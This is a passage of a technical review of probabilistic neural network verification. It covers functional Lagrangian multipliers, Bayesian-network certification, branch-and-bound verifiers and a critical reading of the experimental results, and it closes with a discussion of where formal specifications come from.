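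The condition on ψ covers average softmax probabilities and the probability of an event, which is the expectation of a function equal to 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. It does not cover quantities such as the variance of an output. Bounds on these quantities are still sound, but the theorem doesn't imply that some choice of multipliers makes them exact.

When the network is deterministic and the specification is linear, linear multipliers λₖ(x) = θₖᵀx recover the 2018 dual. Quadratic multipliers, combined with a semidefinite relaxation of each layer's problem, give the same bound as a semidefinite method that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published in 2018.

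### What better multipliers buy

A single random layer is enough to show the difference. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, let the layer's output X be uniform between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, and let the task be to bound E[exp(−X)]. For any function λ, an upper bound is

max over y in [0, 1] of (exp(−y) − λ(y)) + max over x in [0, 1] of E[λ(X) | x].

| Multiplier λ(y) | Output piece | Input piece | Upper bound |
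|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.632y | 1 | −0.158 | 0.842 |
| −0.984y + 0.402y² | 1 | −0.2125 | 0.7875 |
| exp(−y) | 0 | 0.7869 | 0.7869 (exact) |

With no multiplier, the bound uses only the fact that X lies between 0 and 1. The best linear multiplier also uses the mean of X, which is never below 1/4. This amounts to replacing the exponential with its chord. The quadratic multiplier also uses the spread of X and comes within 0.001 of the exact answer.

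Berrada and colleagues' toy example contains an error, though it does not affect their theorem. The example's layer draws from a normal distribution centred on the square of the input and truncated to the range 0 to 1, and they treat the centre as the mean. Under their conditions the centre is 1, but truncation lowers the mean to 0.54. Their stated upper bound of 0.37 is therefore below the true value, which is about 0.61. With the correct mean, linear multipliers give an upper bound of 0.66.

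### Exponential multipliers and the softmax

In a Bayesian network, linear multipliers make the middle pieces easy to solve because only the mean of each weight enters the formula. The spread of the weights then affects those pieces only through the neurons' intervals. Similarly, a linear multiplier after the first layer uses only the mean of any input noise. For OOD detection under a family of noise distributions, Berrada and colleagues therefore added an exponential term:

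λ₁(x) = αᵀx + exp(γᵀx + κ).

They assume that the noise ω has mean zero, is independent from pixel to pixel, and satisfies E[exp(tωᵢ)] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every number t, which limits how often large values occur. If the first layer computes W(μ + ω) + b from an image μ, the expected exponential is a product with one factor per pixel, and

E[exp(γᵀX₁ + κ)] ≤ exp(γᵀ(Wμ + b) + κ + σ²‖Wᵀγ‖²/2).

The printed bound leaves out the term γᵀWμ. The gain over the worst case comes from the pixels changing independently. If a neuron adds up 784 pixels and each can change by up to 0.04, the sum can change by up to 31, but its standard deviation is at most 1.12.

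In the experiment, the noise stays within ±0.04 and σ is 0.1. By Hoeffding's lemma, any zero-mean noise within those limits satisfies the inequality with σ = 0.04, so requiring it with σ = 0.1 excludes no additional noise distributions. Using σ = 0.04 would have given a tighter bound for the same family.

The output piece contains the softmax, so with a linear multiplier the verifier must maximise a weighted sum of softmax probabilities minus a linear function of the logits, over a box. At the maximum, each logit is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which makes 3^d combinations for d labels. For each combination, setting the derivatives to zero gives a polynomial equation in one unknown, so the algorithm can list every candidate and keep the best. An approximate maximum is enough during the search for good multipliers, but the final certificate requires the exact one.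 Ten labels give 59,049 combinations, which a cluster can check in milliseconds, regardless of the size of the network. A thousand labels would give about 10⁴⁷⁷, which makes the exact step infeasible.

### The missing tails

The derivation assumes that every layer's output stays within a finite box. Dropout satisfies this assumption but Gaussian weights do not, so Berrada and colleagues truncate each weight's distribution at three standard deviations. The probability that a single weight falls inside that range is 0.9973. The probability that all weights do is about 0.07 for 1,000 independent weights and below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for 100,000. The certificate therefore applies to the truncated model, and almost every draw of weights from the original model falls outside the truncated range.

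The two models may still make similar predictions, because truncation reduces each weight's standard deviation by little more than 1%, but the certificate doesn't establish this. Suppose the certificate shows that the average probability of some label is at most 0.5 in the truncated model with 1,000 weights. If nothing is known about the draws that truncation excludes, the upper bound for the original model is 0.07 × 0.5 + 0.93, or about 0.97.

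A wider cut would fix this. With a cut at 4.4 standard deviations, 1,000 weights all fall inside with probability 99%. For 100,000 weights, the same probability requires 5.3 standard deviations. A wider cut also widens the neurons' intervals, which loosens the bounds. The same probabilities apply to the method of Wicker and colleagues, but it accounts for them by counting any weights outside its boxes as unsafe.

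### Certifying the whole posterior

*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) removed the truncation for Gaussian posteriors. It works backwards from the last layer, computing the expected output as a function of each layer's value. This is the same recursion that defines the optimal multipliers in Theorem 1. It bounds each function above and below with piecewise linear functions, using a known formula for the mean of a ReLU applied to a Gaussian variable. Separate bounds cover the tails, where a Gaussian shrinks faster than a linear function grows.

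On regression, Adams and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds than functional Lagrangians did. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on data from a robot arm, they guaranteed an average output range of width 0.07, compared with 31.3 for functional Lagrangians with a cutoff at five standard deviations. They say the gap arises because the older method allows for the worst combination of weights at each layer, while theirs averages over the weights.

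On small convolutional networks, however, functional Lagrangians certified larger changes than BNN-DP. For images of clothing, they certified changes of 0.00112 per pixel, compared with 0.00065 for BNN-DP, but took 546 seconds on average, compared with 3.7. Adams and colleagues attributed the larger changes to the missing part of the posterior. That explains little when the cutoff is five standard deviations, because even 100,000 independent weights would all fall within it with probability 0.94.

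Work on the stricter notion also continued. Wicker and colleagues used boxes of one fixed size, and a box that is slightly too small in each of thousands of dimensions has almost no probability. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) enlarges each safe box until the check fails. A second version stretches the box further in directions where the network's gradient indicates little danger. The resulting lower bounds were up to 40% tighter. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) bounds both notions in one framework, and according to Batten and colleagues it handles the averaged condition without a bounded posterior.

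### Branch and bound with probabilities

Other recent verifiers keep the weights fixed and assume one known input distribution, which is less general than a family of distributions but allows complete methods. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, cut the input space into boxes and use linear bounds to identify boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The probabilities of these boxes give lower and upper bounds on the probability that an input is safe, and further cuts make the bounds converge.

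For example, with 2 subtracted from the true logit, the small two-neuron network from the start violates its specification near the corner (−1, 1), so no worst-case proof exists. Suppose instead that the inputs are uniform over the square and the specification allows a violation probability of at most 10%. Splitting the square into quarters makes it possible to prove three of them safe, so the violation probability is at most 25%. Quartering the undecided squares lowers this bound to 12.5%, and a third round lowers it to 9.4%, which proves the specification. The true probability is 6.25%.

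On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Boetius and colleagues' algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. It also handles conditions that combine several probabilities, such as a fairness rule that a disadvantaged group's chance of a favourable decision must be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. They proved the algorithm sound, and complete except in borderline cases where a condition holds with exact equality, but they did not deal with rounding errors. Bayesian neural networks remain harder to verify because they usually have far more random weights than an ordinary network has inputs.

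Splitting the input space also becomes slow when there are many inputs. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on the sign of a neuron's input instead. In the small network, one split on z₁ is enough to compute the violation probability exactly. F is −3 when z₁ is positive and −z₁ − 3 when it is negative, so the violating inputs form a triangle whose area gives a probability of 6.25%. They proved the method sound and complete for ReLU networks, and it outperformed earlier methods on problems with a medium or large number of inputs.

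The difficulty is now in computing the probabilities, because the regions are no longer boxes. Wang and Tsiotras call the calculation easy for Gaussian inputs, but with several constraints it generally has no closed form. For other distributions, they suggest numerical integration or sampling. The proof of soundness does not cover the statistical error in a sampled probability.

In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) verify ordinary norm-bounded robustness, and "probabilistic" refers to the guarantee rather than the specification. They run the network on random inputs to estimate narrower intervals for its neurons, which increased the size of the certified input changes by a factor of up to 3.31 over a related probabilistic method. The result holds with a stated confidence of at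 least 99%, so the verifier is not strictly sound.

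## What the experiments certified and how much it means

The number of cases that an incomplete verifier proves can understate how often a specification holds. Qin and colleagues therefore attacked the same cases that they tried to prove. Let β be the unknown share of test cases in which the specification is true. The verifier proves some of those cases, and the attack, a gradient search with 20 random restarts, finds counterexamples in some of the others. It follows that

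share proved ≤ β ≤ share in which the attack fails.

If the verifier proves 70 cases in 100 and the attack breaks 26, β lies between 70% and 74%, and the verifier missed at most four true cases. A wide gap is harder to interpret, because either a loose relaxation or a weak attack can cause it.

Each case is a small region of inputs, all within δ of one test example in every coordinate. Qin and colleagues would have preferred to cover all reasonable inputs, but they did not know how to define a set such as all reasonable pictures of a digit.

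### The 2019 results

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, Qin and colleagues required the expected distance from the true label to stay below 0.23. In their distance table, any two vehicles are at most 0.22 apart, as are any two animals, while every vehicle is at least 0.26 from every animal. For changes of up to 6/255 per pixel, the share of images proven to meet the requirement was less than 0.9 percentage points below the share on which the attack failed, so the verifier and the attack together settled almost every case. The network had 860,000 parameters, and the linear program took roughly 3 to 10 seconds per image on a desktop machine. However, the network was a favourable case because it had been trained with a method that rewards provable robustness. Qin and colleagues note that standard training generally does not produce networks they can verify.

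The specification for sums of digits gave looser results. It set a strict limit, an expected error of at most 1 in the sum of two digits. If both digits are zeros and the classifier spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine labels, it needs at least 90% confidence in each zero to pass. The main text gives a gap of less than 1.5 points for changes up to 2/255 and about 13 points at 6/255. An appendix gives 4.2 and 19.9 points for what should be the same network and task, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With four digits, the gap was 26.1 points at the smaller change and 51.8 at the larger. At the larger change the verifier proved very little, and even with unaltered images only 53.3% of the four-digit cases met the specification. The entropy specification also had large gaps on a small digit classifier, 19.9 and about 44 points at the same two sizes of change.

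For the pendulum, Qin and colleagues simulated 90,000 pairs of states 0.1 seconds apart and kept 27,000 of them for testing. They used a network with only 120 parameters, partly because the semidefinite solver was slow. Because three numbers describe a state, they could also check the specification by brute force on a grid of about 239,000 points. At δ = 0.02, the grid search found no violation in 73.98% of the test cases, and the verifier proved that the specification held in 70.00%, a gap of 3.98 points. At δ = 0.06, the gap was 22.05 points. The verifier ran about ten times faster than the grid search.

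They call the grid search exhaustive, but a violation can lie between grid points, so 73.98% is, strictly speaking, another upper limit on β. The regions also include positions that a real pendulum can't reach, because the network receives the horizontal and vertical position as separate numbers, and a box around those numbers includes points that don't match the rod's fixed length. Some of the failures may therefore involve impossible states.

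### Whether the score picks the better model

Qin and colleagues also asked whether verification could help choose between two models that perform similarly on ordinary tests. They trained two pendulum models to predict the next state, and penalized only model A for getting the energy wrong and for letting it rise. At δ = 0.06, they proved the energy specification for 64.16% of test cases with model A and 34.53% with model B.

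These figures also show a labelling error. According to the paper, the comparison with the grid search used model A. If so, the grid search would have passed 64.16 + 22.05 = 86.21% of cases at δ = 0.06, more than the 73.98% it passed at δ = 0.02. That is impossible in a sound comparison, because a larger region contains every violation that a smaller one does. The numbers fit model B, for which the verifier would have proved 34.53% out of a possible 56.58% at δ = 0.06.

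Model B predicted single steps better, with an average error of 0.054 against 0.072. But when Qin and colleagues fed each model its own predictions for 200 steps, model A followed the simulated pendulum much more closely and came to rest, while model B kept swinging. A small gain in energy hardly affects the error of a single step, but repeated over many steps it can keep a pendulum moving forever. This striking result is a good argument for checking the property, since the worse model over 200 steps had scored better on single-step error, the usual test.

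The comparison is weaker evidence that formal verification is the way to check whether a model's energy rises. The penalty on rising energy could have produced both the higher score and the better long run, and one pair of models is too few to tell how well the score predicts behaviour in general. Averaging the energy gain over the test set might have separated A from B just as well, with very little computation. Showing that proofs add something would require testing many models, trained in different ways, and comparing the proofs with simple measures like this average.

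The evidence from CIFAR-10 is more limited. Qin and colleagues proved the specification for 93.5% of images with model A and 84.3% with model B, but they don't state the size of the changes these proofs cover. They had trained A to withstand larger changes than B. To show the practical difference between the models, they blended three photographs of vehicles and coloured each blend by the label each model gave it. A's maps contained fewer patches of animal labels than B's. They report no such comparison for the digit sums.

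### The 2021 results

Berrada and colleagues used what they call verification-agnostic networks, which were trained without regard to verification. They measured how much their functional multipliers improved on a baseline of bound propagation alone.

For the Bayesian classifiers of handwritten digits, the score is the percentage of the first 500 test images on which Berrada and colleagues could certify the correct label. For out-of-distribution detection, it is the guaranteed AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the detector gives more confidence to a random familiar image than to a random unfamiliar one. To guarantee it, they replaced the confidence on each unfamiliar image with a proven upper limit over all allowed changes to that image. An attack gives an upper limit on the guaranteed AUC.

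| Network and task | Change per pixel | Bound propagation (%) | With functional multipliers (%) | Under attack (%) | Seconds per image, baseline + added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, one layer of 512 neurons, correct label | 0.025 | 60.2 | 74.6 | 82.8 | 16 + 522 |
| Bayesian, two layers, 1,024 neurons, correct label | 0.001 | 39.4 | 42.4 | 74.8 | 17 + 514 |
| Small Bayesian network, digits against letters | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 | 40 + 39 |
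| Same network and task | 0.03 | 38.5 | 53.1 | 88.6 | 40 + 37 |
| VGG-64 with dropout, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 | 372 + 49 |
| Convolutional network, family of noise distributions | 0.04 | 5.4 | 23.2 | not given | 228 + 761 |

The multipliers improved every score. On the one-layer Bayesian network, they narrowed the range for true robust accuracy from 22.6 points to 8.2, although this result applies to a version of the network with truncated weights. They made little difference on the larger two-layer network, where the range is still over 32 points wide. In the noise experiment, linear multipliers reached only 5.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the exponential term that uses the shape of the noise.

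The added running time varies just as much. The multipliers added 13% for VGG-64, a convolutional network with about half a million parameters, but made the running time more than 30 times as long for the one-layer Bayesian network. At nine minutes an image, the full test set of 10,000 digits would take one graphics processor about two months. Berrada and colleagues used a sample of 500, so the 74.6% has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way when applied to new digits from the same source.

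The results also depend on the intervals that the method starts from, which Berrada and colleagues list as a limitation. Using plain interval arithmetic to compute the intervals for the random weights lowered the one-layer network's certified accuracy from 74.6% to 57.0%. But plain intervals raised the small letter detector's guaranteed AUC from 65.0% to 67.5%, and took about 14 seconds rather than 79. Tighter intervals should never make the best obtainable bound worse, so the search for good multipliers probably ended before finding the best ones.

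The attack figures are also flawed. For the letter detector, the AUC under attack rises from 86.9% to 88.6% when the allowed change grows from 0.01 to 0.03. Any change allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.03, so the attack at 0.03 must have missed more damaging changes. The true worst-case AUC at 0.03 is at most 86.9%.

Berrada and colleagues published their code in Google DeepMind's *jax_verify*, a library for verifying networks written in JAX, Google's software for numerical computing. DeepMind made the repository read-only when it archived it on 21 October 2024, but the open licence still lets anyone copy and adapt the code. The documentation lists functional Lagrangians and eight other methods, including the triangle relaxation, but not the softmax and quadratic relaxations of 2019. Anyone repeating the pendulum experiment would have to program those from the paper.

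Neither DeepMind paper describes a correction for rounding errors, which matter most when a bound passes its threshold by a very small margin. Tsao and Talbot (2026) note in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that even 0.1 has no exact form in a computer's standard number format.

### What a passing network can still do

A correct proof that a classifier meets the semantic specification can guarantee less than the name suggests. The classifier in the earlier three-label example met the specification while labelling an aeroplane a cat, and a classifier can make that mistake with much more confidence and still pass. Since "cat" is 0.28 from "aeroplane", a classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 82% and "aeroplane" the remaining 18% has an expected distance of 0.2296 and passes. One that gives "truck" 80% and "cat" 20% has an expected distance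 of 0.232 and fails, although its most probable label is another vehicle.

An even simpler classifier would ignore the image and give each of the ten labels a probability of 10%. From the published distances, its expected distance is 0.225 for an aeroplane, 0.222 for a ship and less for everything else, so it would pass on every image and score higher than both trained models. This makes the comparison between models A and B hard to interpret. If the heavier robustness training left A less confident in general, that alone could have raised its score, whether or not A had learned more about which labels are alike. A limit on the total probability of all animal labels when the true label is a vehicle would have been closer to the stated purpose. That total is also a weighted sum of softmax probabilities, so the same relaxation would handle it.

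A model can also satisfy the energy specification trivially by predicting that the pendulum never moves, which conserves energy exactly. Specifications of this kind rule out one type of error and are informative only alongside a measure of accuracy. The digit-sum specification, by contrast, measures performance on the task itself, so neither trick would satisfy it.

Guaranteed AUC needs the same caution. A detector that gives every image equal confidence has an AUC of 50%, counting ties as half, and no attack can lower it. The 29.5% guarantee for VGG-64 improves on a bound of zero, but it does not show that the detector beats chance when images can be altered. The attack figure is 67.4%, so the true worst-case AUC could be above or below 50%. The 23.2% guarantee in the noise experiment does not show better-than-chance detection either, and there is no attack figure to provide an upper limit.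 The small Bayesian detector's guarantees of 65.0% and 53.1% prove that it separates digits from letters better than chance under changes of 0.01 and 0.03, but at 0.05 the guarantee drops to 36.1%.

The certified regions are also small. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, too small for an ordinary image file to record. The guarantees for VGG-64 and the two-layer Bayesian networks therefore cover no stored images other than the test images. An image file can record a change of 6/255, and a person can sometimes see it, but two separate photographs almost always differ by more than that somewhere, so a new photograph will almost always lie outside all the certified regions. If it comes from the same source as the test set, the results provide only a statistical estimate that the specification would probably hold around it too. Running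 the verifier on each new image would not help with the semantic specification, because checking it requires the true label. The energy specification needs no label, so in principle a user could cover the pendulum's whole range of motion with small boxes and verify each one, but Qin and colleagues tested only the neighbourhoods of recorded states.

### Where specifications come from

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2019 in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field. Shah liked the comparison between software bugs and failures of AI systems, but argued that advanced AI poses a different kind of problem from those software verification has dealt with before, because nobody can formally specify what we want from it. By contrast, engineers can probably write down formal safety conditions for traffic lights, where mistakes are also very costly.

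Pushmeet Kohli, who led the DeepMind group, accepted much of this. In the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said that "you can only verify what you can specify" and called specification the more critical problem. A verifier can check a network against an equation that describes a concept, but most everyday concepts have no such equation. Kohli gave the example of a car. If you tell someone that a car has four wheels, they may point to a child's scooter. He did not know what language people would use to state their requirements for a system that could attempt any task, but he regarded the problems of present and future systems as basically similar.

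The two papers' specifications support the concern on a small scale. Physics supplies the formula for energy, but there is no comparable theory for how bad it is to confuse two labels, so Qin and colleagues relied on WordNet. In their table, a bird is closer to a frog (0.08) than a cat is to a dog (0.13), and mistaking a car for a truck carries no penalty. In the discussion under the newsletter, Shah described students who specify a sorting program by requiring each element to be smaller than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement without sorting anything. Similarly, the classifier that gives every label 10% satisfies the semantic specification without distinguishing between labels.

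DeepMind's proposed answer is to learn specifications. Kohli and colleagues suggest that people could state part of what they want and that a system could infer the rest from their feedback on its behaviour. When a reader asked whether anyone had described this idea in more detail, Shah knew of nothing. Learning might well produce better specifications than a table of word distances, but a learned specification is itself a trained model. It can be wrong in situations that the feedback never covered, and a proof that another system satisfies it would inherit those errors.
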